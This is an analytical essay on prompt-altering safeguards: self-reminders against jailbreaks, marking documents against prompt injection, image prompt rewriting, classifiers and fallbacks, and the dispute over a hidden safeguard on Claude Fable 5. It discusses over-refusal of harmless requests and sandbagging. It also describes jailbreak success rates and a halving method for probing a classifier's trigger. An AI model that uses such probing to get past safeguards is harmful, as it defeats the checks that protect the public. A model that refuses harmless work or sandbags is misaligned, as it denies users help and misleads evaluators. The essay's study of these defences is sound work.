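A safety reminder is fixed text, instructing the model to behave responsibly, that software adds to the user's request. It is mainly meant to counter jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A jailbreak instructs the model to misbehave, so the reminder gives the model a competing instruction.

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test. The researchers combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with 10 harmful tasks, such as writing fake news, to make 580 requests. They sent these to four models with and without a reminder, and ran the test five times. The reminder stated that the model "should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content". It then asked for a responsible answer to "the following user query",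 and repeated the warning after the query. The table shows how often the jailbreaks succeeded.

| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% |
| Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% |

The reminder helped Vicuna much less than the other models, and Vicuna's developers had put little effort into safety training. The reminder therefore seems to reinforce safety training that a model already has. The 67% figure for ChatGPT is higher than the success rate of an ordinary jailbreak at the time, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that succeeded against ChatGPT more than 20% of the time.

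The reminder's position also mattered. ChatGPT resisted best with text on both sides of the request, less well with text only before it, and worst with text only after it, which is where the provider's sentence appears in the bathroom example. This is some evidence against assuming that the last text in a prompt has the most influence on a model, although newer models may behave differently. The reminder referred to the user in the third person, so it didn't have to pass as the user's own words to work.

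Xie and colleagues checked the reminder for side effects by giving ChatGPT 12 ordinary tasks, such as summarising news and translating English into German. Ten of the 12 scores changed by less than two points. The largest fall, from 72.90% to 69.03%, came on a task where the model decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. ChatGPT seemed to choose the cautious answer, "neither", more often with the reminder.

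Results on these tasks are weak evidence of how a model would answer the parent. Translating a news story requires no caution, but a model that has just read a warning about harmful content might well give a vague answer about bleach. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure the effect on every kind of request. They also noticed that the reminder made ChatGPT pad its answers with statements about its responsibilities as an AI.

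More recent results are less encouraging. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) tested a reminder on three diffusion language models, which fill in words across a whole passage instead of writing one word at a time. With the reminder, the attack still succeeded 69.5% to 72.0% of the time on one standard set of harmful requests. On another, it succeeded more often with the reminder than without it for all three models. The researchers designed their attack for this type of model, so the results may not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude, but they show that a provider can't assume a reminder will help.

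Researchers now use the method mostly as a baseline, a simple defence that new ones should outperform. *Beyond the Prompt* (November 2026) still uses the 2023 wording, which tells the model to be "a responsible ChatGPT", although the model it tests is a diffusion model and not ChatGPT.

A provider can leave most harmless requests unaltered by attaching a reminder only when something triggers it, as Anthropic does with Claude. The reminder then depends on the accuracy of the trigger, which is often a classifier that could have blocked the request instead.

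### Marking documents and redacting personal details

A web page or an email may contain instructions aimed at the model rather than at human readers. To stop the model from obeying them, software can mark the document as data:

1. The software puts a marker before and after the document. A random string is best, because the document's author cannot guess it and type a false ending.
2. An instruction elsewhere in the context tells the model that anything between the markers is material to read, not a command.
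3. In stricter versions, the software also changes the document itself, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character, so that no line appears without a mark.

Marking a document that the provider's own software fetched does not alter the user's input. But if the user pasted an email into their message, the provider has to work out where the email begins and add markers inside the user's text. This alteration is easier to defend than most because it gives the model more accurate information about who wrote each part.

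Marking can still go wrong when a user wants the model to follow the instructions in a document, as in "Do what my manager asks in this email." Replacing spaces could also break a Python program, because spaces at the start of a line have a meaning in Python. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models judge who is speaking more by style than by label, which suggests that a persuasive document could sometimes influence a model despite its markers.

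Redaction software looks for patterns, such as a run of 16 digits, or uses a small model to find names and addresses, and replaces each match with a placeholder. A good system gives each person a separate placeholder and restores the names in the reply. A crude system can ruin a request by replacing both a landlord's name and a tenant's with "[NAME]", so that the prompt no longer shows who owes the rent.

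Redacting sensitive details from a user's message can keep them out of stored records, future training data and any outside program the model calls, but the provider has already received them. Software on the user's own device could keep the details from the provider too, and could show the user the redacted text before sending it.

### Rewriting image prompts

Image generators have the longest public record of altered prompts. One of them, OpenAI's DALL·E 2, tended to draw people in stereotyped ways. For example, a request for a chief executive usually produced a white man. In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique for prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

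The announcement did not explain the technique, which press reports later described as adding words such as "Black" or "female" to the prompt without showing them to the user. According to NBC News' *No quick fix*, the data scientist Max Woolf, who had early access, complained on the day of the announcement that the updated system followed his prompts less accurately. Other testers agreed. These complaints are anecdotal, but OpenAI's figure could not have detected the problem because it measured the variety of the pictures, not whether they still matched the request.

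DALL·E 3, released in 2023, made prompt rewriting routine. Inside ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 talked to the user and wrote the prompt that the image model received. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that GPT-4 rewrote prompts to make vague requests more interesting by adding details, describe people more specifically, replace branded objects with generic ones and remove the names of public figures.

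OpenAI scored several ways of rewriting prompts on how closely they followed its own guidelines. Better instructions to ChatGPT raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second round of rewriting by GPT-4 raised it to 75.3. OpenAI launched without the second round because of its effects on speed, performance and users' experience. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and because they measure success by OpenAI's standards, they do not reflect whether users liked what GPT-4 added.

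OpenAI warned that rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt" and may not suit individual users. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to nonhuman things.

The system card also shows why altering the prompt was not enough. An early version sometimes drew public figures whom nobody had named, which removing names from prompts could not prevent, so OpenAI added a classifier that checked the finished images. OpenAI also used a classifier to detect unwanted suggestive pictures. When it detected one, the system generated a new picture from the same prompt while steering the image model away from suggestive content. In a test on prompts chosen to provoke such pictures, the rate fell to 0.7%.

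In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced historical scenes with people of implausible ethnicities, and Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

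Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote about tuning and did not mention rewritten prompts. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that critics thought Gemini was modifying prompts. Either method could have produced the same pictures, because the underlying rule was at fault. A prompt for the signers of the Declaration of Independence does not mention race, but the signers were all white. Software that adds variety whenever a prompt doesn't specify race has to recognise when the request already implies it.

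Maginative reports that Adobe's image generator instead defaulted to ethnicities common in the user's region, unless the prompt named one. This default would not have solved the historical problem, but users could at least override it.

### How much rewriting cost users in an experiment

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how automatic prompt rewriting affected people with a definite goal. The researchers recruited participants in December 2023 through Prolific, a website for online studies, and analysed results from 1,893 people, who submitted more than 18,000 prompts. Each person had 25 minutes and at least 10 attempts to reproduce one of 15 target pictures by writing prompts. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best picture was in the top fifth earned another $8.

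The researchers assigned people at random to one of three systems without telling them which:

- DALL·E 2
- DALL·E 3, with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt, as it did by default
- DALL·E 3, with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged

None of the participants knew that software might rewrite their prompts.

The researchers scored each prompt by generating 10 pictures from it and averaging their similarity to the target. A separate model turned every picture, including the target, into a list of numbers that represented its content and appearance. The similarity between the target's list *u* and a new picture's list *v* is *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖), which is higher when the two lists have more similar proportions.

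DALL·E 3 users whose prompts GPT-4 was told to leave alone scored 0.0164 higher than DALL·E 2 users, while those whose prompts it rewrote scored only 0.0069 higher. Rewriting therefore erased about 58% of the better model's gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

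The true loss may have been larger, since GPT-4 did not always follow the instruction to leave prompts unchanged. On the other hand, the 58% loss is a large share of a fairly small gain, because the full advantage of DALL·E 3 was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The task also put rewriting at an unusual disadvantage, since copying a picture requires the model to follow every word. Someone who types "a nice birthday card" may be glad of the extra detail.

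The study also suggests that rewriting might do lasting damage. About half of DALL·E 3's advantage came from the model itself. The rest came from participants, who wrote longer and more detailed prompts once they saw what the model could do. Jahani and colleagues argue that automatic rewriting can interfere with this learning. That seems likely, because people learn from trial and error only if the result depends on what they tried. But the study had no group that could see the rewritten prompts, so its results don't separate the harm of rewriting from the harm of hiding it.

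### Safeguards that leave the prompt alone

A classifier can stop a dangerous request without changing its wording. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic wrote a list of allowed and forbidden content, which permits a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Anthropic then used Claude and this list to generate thousands of examples for training the classifiers.

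Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype. In more than 3,000 hours, none of the 183 participants found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so the company revised it.

Anthropic tested the new version of its classifiers on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the computing required by 23.7%. In a public trial, four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight questions set for them, one with a universal jailbreak.

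*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Constitutional Classifiers. A program that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the prompt and reply together. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. During a month on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

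Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system needs about 1% more computing and has a low refusal rate, about 0.05% of requests. It presents that rate as an 87% fall from the original 0.38%, which is a generous comparison. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their systems with one another, their version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the improvement was closer to a third.

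It is low partly because the system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic drew the boundary much more widely for Claude Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests redirected to a less capable one, because the alternative was to delay the launch for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. An update in August cut these redirections by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Researchers in fields such as virology still cannot rely on the model.

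Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it blocks out of caution a "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models to be more confident that the classifiers would catch harmful requests. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier stopped one known way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases. This result is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop techniques that nobody has tried yet.

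The effect on harmless work can be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which examines independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The fallback model could have answered a good share of the blocked questions, so the tester probably gave no credit for many of them. On a set of longer tasks, Fable 5 succeeded at 22.8% of those it handled itself, and the fallback model succeeded at 17.6% of those diverted to it. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, but users still got a good deal of help with them.

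The apps notify users of each fallback and now let them turn off automatic switching, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. With switching off, a flagged message pauses the conversation, and the user can reword it. The checks also cover files, memories and search results, so users may lose access to Fable 5 because of text they never wrote. Anthropic also charges for certain requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything, to discourage coordinated attacks.

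### Comparing the safeguards

The figures in the table come from different models, years and attackers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Safeguard | Harm prevented | Harmless requests affected | Cost | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder | Jailbreaks of ChatGPT fell from 67% to 19% in 2023; no reliable benefit for three diffusion models in 2026 | Every request, if always on; little effect on ordinary tasks | About 40 extra words per request | Nothing, without a notice |
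| Rewriting image prompts | More varied pictures of people and fewer public figures, by the provider's own measures | 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage lost in a copying task | Extra work by a language model | Nothing, unless the app shows the new prompt |
| Refusal by the model alone | Claude stopped 14% of 10,000 generated jailbreaks | Gemini refused some harmless image requests | No separate software to run | That the model declined |
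| Classifier that blocks | Over 95% of generated jailbreaks stopped | 0.38 points more refusals in 2025; 0.05% of requests flagged in 2026 | 23.7% more computing in 2025; about 1% in 2026 | That the provider blocked the request |
| Fallback | Depends on the classifier and on what the weaker model can do | Almost all biology requests at Fable 5's launch; about 85% fewer since August | The classifier, plus a second reply | Which model answered |

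Reminders are cheap and need no access to the model's internals, so they suit a developer who can't build a classifier. A large provider that can build one has less justification for using reminders. For dangerous information, classifiers seem to stop more attacks, and they leave nearly all harmless requests unaltered.

If dangerous requests are rare enough, even an excellent classifier flags more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 requests in every million are dangerous, and a classifier catches all of them but also flags 0.05% of the rest. For every million requests, it will flag the 10 dangerous ones and about 500 harmless ones. Anything the provider then does to flagged requests, such as altering them, will affect about 50 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

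This is a strong reason to prefer a response whose mistakes harmless users can report. A biologist whose request goes to a weaker model, for example, can complain to Anthropic, which asks for such reports and uses them to narrow its safeguards. Anthropic warned developers that Fable 5's checks prioritized robustness and would sometimes catch harmless technical work. If Anthropic had altered those requests instead, some users would have received slightly worse answers, and Anthropic would have learned of fewer of the errors.

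### Which aims need an altered prompt

A provider can keep dangerous information from users without altering their prompts. It can refuse, block the reply or use a fallback, and it can do all three openly. It may have reasons to hide the safeguard, but whether to hide it is a separate decision from how it works.

The case for adding text is stronger when the model should answer only part of a question. A classifier that blocks the parent's question also blocks the useful part of the answer, which is the warning about acids and ammonia. An instruction to leave out amounts lets the model give that warning. But the provider can put that instruction under the system label instead of in the user's message. The self-reminder experiment did not compare labels, so the instruction may work better in the user's message. A provider that relies on this advantage should have to demonstrate it.

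Providers may need to rewrite some prompts to produce varied pictures of people, because an image model often accepts only a single description, with no separate place for the provider's instructions. Better training could eventually remove this need. Until then, the app can treat the added details as a default that the user can change. For public figures, checking the finished picture catches cases that removing names from the prompt would miss.

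Redacting sensitive data and marking pasted documents are the safety measures that most clearly require altering the user's input, because they remove text from the message or add to it. Hiding these changes from the user does not make either measure safer. Someone who types a card number has good reason to know that the model will not see it, and someone who pastes in a suspicious email would probably be glad to know that the model will not follow instructions in it.

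## The case for secrecy and the Claude Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that it intended to hide from users. It reasoned that people can learn to get around a safeguard they can see. The company dropped the secrecy in less than two days, after a public outcry, but other providers could make the same argument and might hold to it longer.

### What Anthropic announced

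Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 on June 9. The model's visible safeguards sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's output).

On page 13 of the 319-page system card, Anthropic described a further safeguard for requests to help with frontier model development, meaning the building of language models about as capable as the best available. Its examples were the software for a model's main stage of training, systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the model less effective on them through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or light fine-tuning. In the passage that Ready publicised, the company wrote that "these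 safeguards will not be visible to the user". It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic had published the policy but planned to hide each use of it. Comcast behaved worse, since it denied interfering with its customers' traffic until outsiders proved that it had. Anthropic's critics learned of the safeguard from the company's own system card, and might never have found it by testing the model. But few users read system cards, and those who did would still not have known which of their answers Anthropic had weakened.

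Anthropic may never have altered a prompt under this policy. It listed prompt modification as only one possible method, and later described the first version of the safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which fits a steering vector or a fine-tuned variant better than a sentence added to the prompt. Either way, the user would have received a deliberately weakened answer with no sign of the change.

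### How the policy changed

Critics began objecting within hours. Anthropic reversed the policy late on June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity. A spokesperson warned that the change might mean more false positives for users while the company refined its classifiers, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

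Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and listed the changes at the front. It rewrote section 1.5, which describes the safeguards, and removed a footnote about how well models with the earlier safeguard behaved. Readers who want the original wording must rely on copies made at the time.

The footnote appeared in a section on the risk that the model might, on its own initiative, undermine research at other AI companies. Anthropic was assessing this risk while planning to give some of those companies worse answers.

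Anthropic kept some information about the hidden version in section 7.6 because it bore on the model's welfare. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company calls apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase these signs of distress. In interviews, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, raised concerns about the hidden safeguards and preferred the visible replacement. A model's stated preference is weak evidence of what providers owe their users. The prototypes' failures are more informative because they suggest that it is hard to make a model slightly worse at one subject without otherwise damaging its reasoning.

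Access to both models stopped on June 12 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, but that was a separate matter.

Anthropic kept the restriction after it stopped keeping it secret. Anthropic explains in a note that when it tested Fable 5.1 for the September system card, requests that its classifiers blocked because they involved AI research were sent to Opus 5 instead. For the newest version, released in November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) emphasises safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies these safeguards as the main difference between Fable and Mythos, which is available to approved organisations. So if Anthropic still restricts help with frontier development, the restriction probably applies to both models.

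### Who objected to what

The critics agreed about the secrecy much more than they agreed about the restriction. The table gives six of their views.

| Critic | View of the restriction | View of the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI | Legitimate, even if the motive is partly commercial | Unacceptable |
| Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI | Later accepted Fable's other safeguards as crude but necessary | "Secret sabotage" |
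| Nathan Lambert, who researches open models | Easier to support if it had worked like the visible safeguards | Misleads users |
| Simon Willison, programmer | Anthropic should drop it | Wrong, and he welcomed the reversal |
| Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI | Increases the leading company's power | Sabotage of other researchers |
| Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher | Slows scientific progress | Mocked the idea of a model acting "a bit dumb" about AI |

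Mowshowitz makes the clearest case for accepting the restriction but rejecting the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, he argues that Anthropic may keep its best model from helping competitors, whether for safety reasons, business reasons or both. He also thinks some critics overreacted, and he praises the company for reversing the decision without first trying to defend it in public. But he considers hidden changes intolerable because users would start to worry about every request.

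Lambert was less satisfied. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that the visible filters were frustrating but consistent, and within Anthropic's rights. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned". After the reversal, he credited the company for acting quickly but said this did not fully repair the broken trust.

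Willison and Howard would have had reasons to object to the restriction even if Anthropic had shown a notice from the start. Their criticism may be right, but it is not relevant to whether a provider should hide a restriction.

### The argument from probing

In its statement to developers, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Combined with the reasons in the system card, its argument has four premises:

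1. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it.
2. A visible safeguard must therefore cover a wider range of requests, so it catches more harmless ones.
3. A hidden safeguard is harder to probe, so it can be narrow.
4. The risk from helping other developers build frontier models is serious enough to justify the cost of hiding the safeguard.

#### How probing works

Mowshowitz compares the notice from a visible safeguard to an oracle that attackers can use to learn what the classifier will catch. Suppose a request has 16 sentences, and one of them triggers the notice. The sender can delete half the sentences and try again. If the notice disappears, the trigger was in the deleted half. Four such tests will find the sentence, and the sender can then reword it until the request gets through.

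Anthropic could suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier, but this would do little to stop its main targets. According to Mowshowitz, the company clarified that it was mostly worried about foreign adversaries, who can easily replace a banned account. The first premise is therefore true, and it matters most for those adversaries.

The same reasoning should apply with more force to biological weapons, where a successful evasion could kill people, yet Anthropic kept those safeguards visible. Lambert asked why it had not built a similar classifier for AI research. Anthropic's later statement largely explains why: making a visible safeguard robust takes time, and the company wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. Probing gave it a reason either to hide the safeguard or to delay the release. It hid the safeguard, and when that failed, it announced a visible replacement within two days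 and accepted more false positives.

#### Whether visible safeguards must be broad

Fable 5's visible safeguards were broad at first. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, asked the model "What is protein?" the day after its release, and the question triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. By the following day, Fable 5 answered it normally.

A broad safeguard can interrupt a model often without lowering its scores by much. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, and the safeguards redirected 20.9% of trials to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore lowered the score by less than four percentage points, but that drop removed most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8.

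The visible safeguards have since become narrower. Anthropic's August update removed most of the biology blocks, and the cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Much of the original breadth therefore came from haste, and Anthropic could reduce it without hiding anything.

The safeguards will probably remain somewhat broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the August update still barred work in fields such as toxicology, where harmless and dangerous uses overlap. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards because the model was better at hacking. The second premise is therefore partly right, but it supports temporary inconvenience better than permanent secrecy.

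#### Whether hidden safeguards are narrow

A safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic will not affect nearly all users' requests equally, but most users will see no change. However, the figure combines harmless requests with any from people building dangerous systems, so readers cannot tell from it how many of the affected requests would be harmless. Outsiders could not check the estimate, and Mowshowitz found many people on Twitter who were sure the true rate was higher.

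The safeguard might also have affected a few customers heavily. If those customers sent 0.6% of all traffic, for example, an intervention in 0.03% of traffic would affect 5% of their requests.

Mowshowitz suggests comparing the hidden safeguard with a visible one that affects ten times as many requests. If the same share of affected requests is harmless in both cases, the hidden safeguard does less total harm only if each of its mistakes does less than ten times as much harm as a visible mistake. A user who sees a notice might lose two minutes rewording the request or reading an answer from Opus 4.8, while one who spends an hour following bad advice loses thirty times as much time.

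An hour is a low estimate. A hospital research team training a model to find tumours might ask why its training runs keep failing partway through. If a classifier wrongly flags the question as frontier development and Anthropic weakens the answer, the team may change the wrong setting and repeat a week-long training run. If Anthropic had openly refused to answer, the team would have turned to a colleague or another model that afternoon.

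Anthropic did not say how much worse the model's answers would become. It may have planned only to leave out advanced techniques, which would have done less harm than giving wrong advice. Even then, users who believe they have the model's best advice may stop looking for better answers too soon.

### How much suspicion is mistaken

A hidden safeguard also changes how people interpret answers that nobody has touched. Suppose a provider secretly alters 5% of a researcher's requests. The researcher gets poor answers to 80% of the altered requests and to 20% of the others, because models make mistakes without any interference. The chance that a poor answer came from an altered request is:

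(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

In 1,000 requests, the provider alters 50, and 40 of those lead to poor answers. Another 190 poor answers come from the 950 unaltered requests. If the researcher blames the provider for all 230 poor answers, they will be wrong 190 times. If they never blame the provider, they will treat 40 weakened answers as the model's best effort, and may abandon a good idea because of one of them.

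With a notice, the researcher would know which 50 requests the provider had affected. They could then treat the other 190 poor answers as ordinary mistakes and try to fix them by explaining the problem better.

An average customer's suspicions would nearly always be mistaken. If the provider alters 0.03% of requests and the other assumptions stay the same, only about one poor answer in 830 comes from an altered request. Anthropic could fairly say that such a customer has almost nothing to fear, but the customer cannot confirm this from experience and does not know whether their work resembles what the classifier is designed to detect. Mowshowitz argues that if people worry about 3% of their requests because of a safeguard that affects 0.03%, the worry is a larger problem than the safeguard.

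By the same arithmetic, an attacker could detect alterations more easily. Someone who is really building a rival model might have half of their requests altered, in which case a poor answer would have an 80% chance of coming from an altered request. They could also send each question nine times and assume interference whenever most answers were poor. If the answers were independent, this method would be right about 98% of the time.

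Real attackers would find detection harder than that. A model may repeat the same mistake in all nine answers, and an expensive experiment may be the only way to discover that its advice about training is poor. Hiding the safeguard does make it harder to probe, so the third premise holds. But a well-funded laboratory can afford far more tests than a hospital's research team, and the secrecy would probably mislead the hospital team for longer.

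### The effect on outside evaluation

Researchers outside AI companies test models to find out what they can do and how dangerous they may be. The ability to speed up AI research is one of those they most want to measure, and Anthropic planned to reduce it in secret. *Understanding AI* reports that critics expected the policy to interfere with academic testing and public-interest AI research.

Suppose Fable 5 could solve 60% of a set of AI research tasks, but a hidden safeguard affected 30% of the tasks and halved the model's success on those. An evaluator would measure 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%. That result would be accurate for Fable 5 as customers receive it, but it would understate the danger if someone stole the model or bypassed the safeguard. The evaluator could not work out the 60% from the 51%.

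A disappointing score could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the provider has intervened, or that the model is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Evaluators look for sandbagging because a model that hides its abilities could be dangerous. If the provider hides a safeguard, they might mistake its effects for sandbagging, or dismiss real sandbagging as an effect of the safeguard.

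Visible fallback avoids most of this confusion because evaluators can count the affected tasks and report them separately, as Anthropic did for Terminal-Bench. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with fallback switched on and found that the combined system behaved slightly worse on several measures because the replacement models were less well aligned. Fallback can therefore reduce safety, but evaluators can measure the effect.

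A provider could reply that it can give trusted evaluators a version without the safeguard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic before the release. Private access protects the most important tests, but it lets the provider choose who can check its work. A graduate student testing Anthropic's claims independently would have studied the weakened model without knowing it.

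### Safety and commercial motives

Anthropic's safety reason for the restriction was that its model might speed up other developers whose systems would be as dangerous as its own but have weaker protections. In the system card, Anthropic admits it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It expected the most dangerous developers to ignore its terms of service. A classifier can act against users who break those terms, so this is a sensible case for enforcing the restriction with software.

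The restriction also protected Anthropic's business. Goldman notes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. Howard complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the technology would advance anyway and the company would gain power over everyone else. Anthropic can answer that its safeguards are better than its rivals', though most of those rivals presumably believe the same about their own.

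Mowshowitz also saw a tension in the system card. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was nowhere near able to replace its senior researchers and had not crossed the company's threshold for dangerously accelerating AI research. Yet it considered the model capable enough to withhold from competitors. Both judgements can be right, since a tool may help a rival a great deal without replacing anyone. But they make the fourth premise look weaker, because the risk meant to justify unusual secrecy fell below the company's own threshold for serious concern.

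None of this proves that the safety reason was insincere. When a policy serves both safety and profit, outsiders can't tell from the policy alone which one the company cared about. The pattern of interventions could give them some evidence. If the classifier flagged rival companies' engineers but not university researchers, for example, Anthropic's account would become more believable. The secrecy would have hidden that evidence from everyone except Anthropic.

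The people affected were also paying customers. According to Interconnects, Fable 5 cost twice as much as current Opus models, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Because Fable 5 would still have answered the flagged requests, customers would presumably have paid full price for answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. Customers whom the classifier had flagged by mistake could fairly complain about this, unlike those who were breaking the company's terms.

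In Anthropic's defence, Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company trains its models to avoid some subjects, and that users cannot see the effects of that training either. He thinks the critics were really arguing about how much hidden influence to accept. But training affects all of a model's users alike, so they can compare experiences and learn how it behaves. The hidden safeguard would have given two people different versions of Fable 5 under the same name, depending on how a classifier labelled their requests.

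### Publicity and Kerckhoffs's principle

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret policies in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if making its principle public would defeat the action's purpose or inevitably lead everyone to resist it. A plan to break a treaty as soon as it becomes inconvenient fails the test, since nobody would sign a treaty with a country that announced it.

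Anthropic's policy passes the first half of the test. It could still have worked after the company published it, because a rival developer would not have known which answers to distrust. Similarly, a city can announce that it uses unmarked police cars without saying where they are. The second half is harder to judge. Publication provoked enough resistance to end the policy, but some of the critics would have resisted any restriction, and Kant meant opposition that any reasonable person would share.

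Kant also warned that although a policy that cannot be made public is unjust, a public policy may be unjust too, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide their intentions. Anthropic's reversal showed that it did not have that kind of power. Still, a company with the best available model can announce terms its customers dislike and expect many of them to stay.

Security engineers have a more practical rule, which dates to 1883. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that year that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a small secret that users can easily change, has to stay hidden. By this standard, a safeguard that stops working once attackers know about it is badly designed.

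Kerckhoffs's principle counts against relying on secrecy, but it applies imperfectly to classifiers. A classifier has no key that a provider can replace after an attack. Its secret is the boundary between the requests it allows and those it flags, and every notice reveals a little about where that boundary is. A provider can follow the principle by publishing how its safeguard works and still worry about what individual notices reveal.

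Cryptographers have faced this problem too. When some servers rejected an encrypted message, they reported whether the extra bytes that filled out the decrypted text to a standard length were in the right form. In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker could work out the original text by sending many altered messages and noting the responses. One remedy was to return the same error for every kind of failure, so that the sender learned that the message had failed but not why.

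This remedy did not require the server in Vaudenay's example to pretend that the message had succeeded. A provider could likewise tell users that it has restricted an answer, but not which rule or words triggered the restriction. Attackers could still use such notices to search for the boundary, as in the example of the 16 sentences, but each attempt would teach them less.

### Where secrecy is already normal

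People accept some secrecy from companies that fight abuse. Email services do not publish the exact rules of their spam filters, and banks do not explain which patterns make them suspect a stolen card. If they did, spammers and thieves would quickly adapt.

In most of these cases, though, the company hides the rule but shows the result. A message the filter catches by mistake usually goes to a spam folder, where the recipient can find it. When a bank declines a card, the customer finds out at the till and can phone to say the purchase is genuine. The people affected discover these mistakes because they can see that something has happened.

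Some email services do delete suspected spam without telling anyone. This is closer to Anthropic's original plan, and it causes a similar problem because the sender of a genuine message that gets deleted waits for a reply that never comes. Services can defend silently deleting obvious junk because they handle enormous volumes and almost nobody wants to read the junk. A question to Fable 5 about training a model is much more likely than obvious junk to come from someone doing honest work.

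The best precedent for hiding an event from the customer is the reporting of suspected money laundering. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, and the law forbids them to tell the customer, because a warning could help a criminal move the money or destroy records. This secrecy can be justified even though many of the reported customers are innocent.

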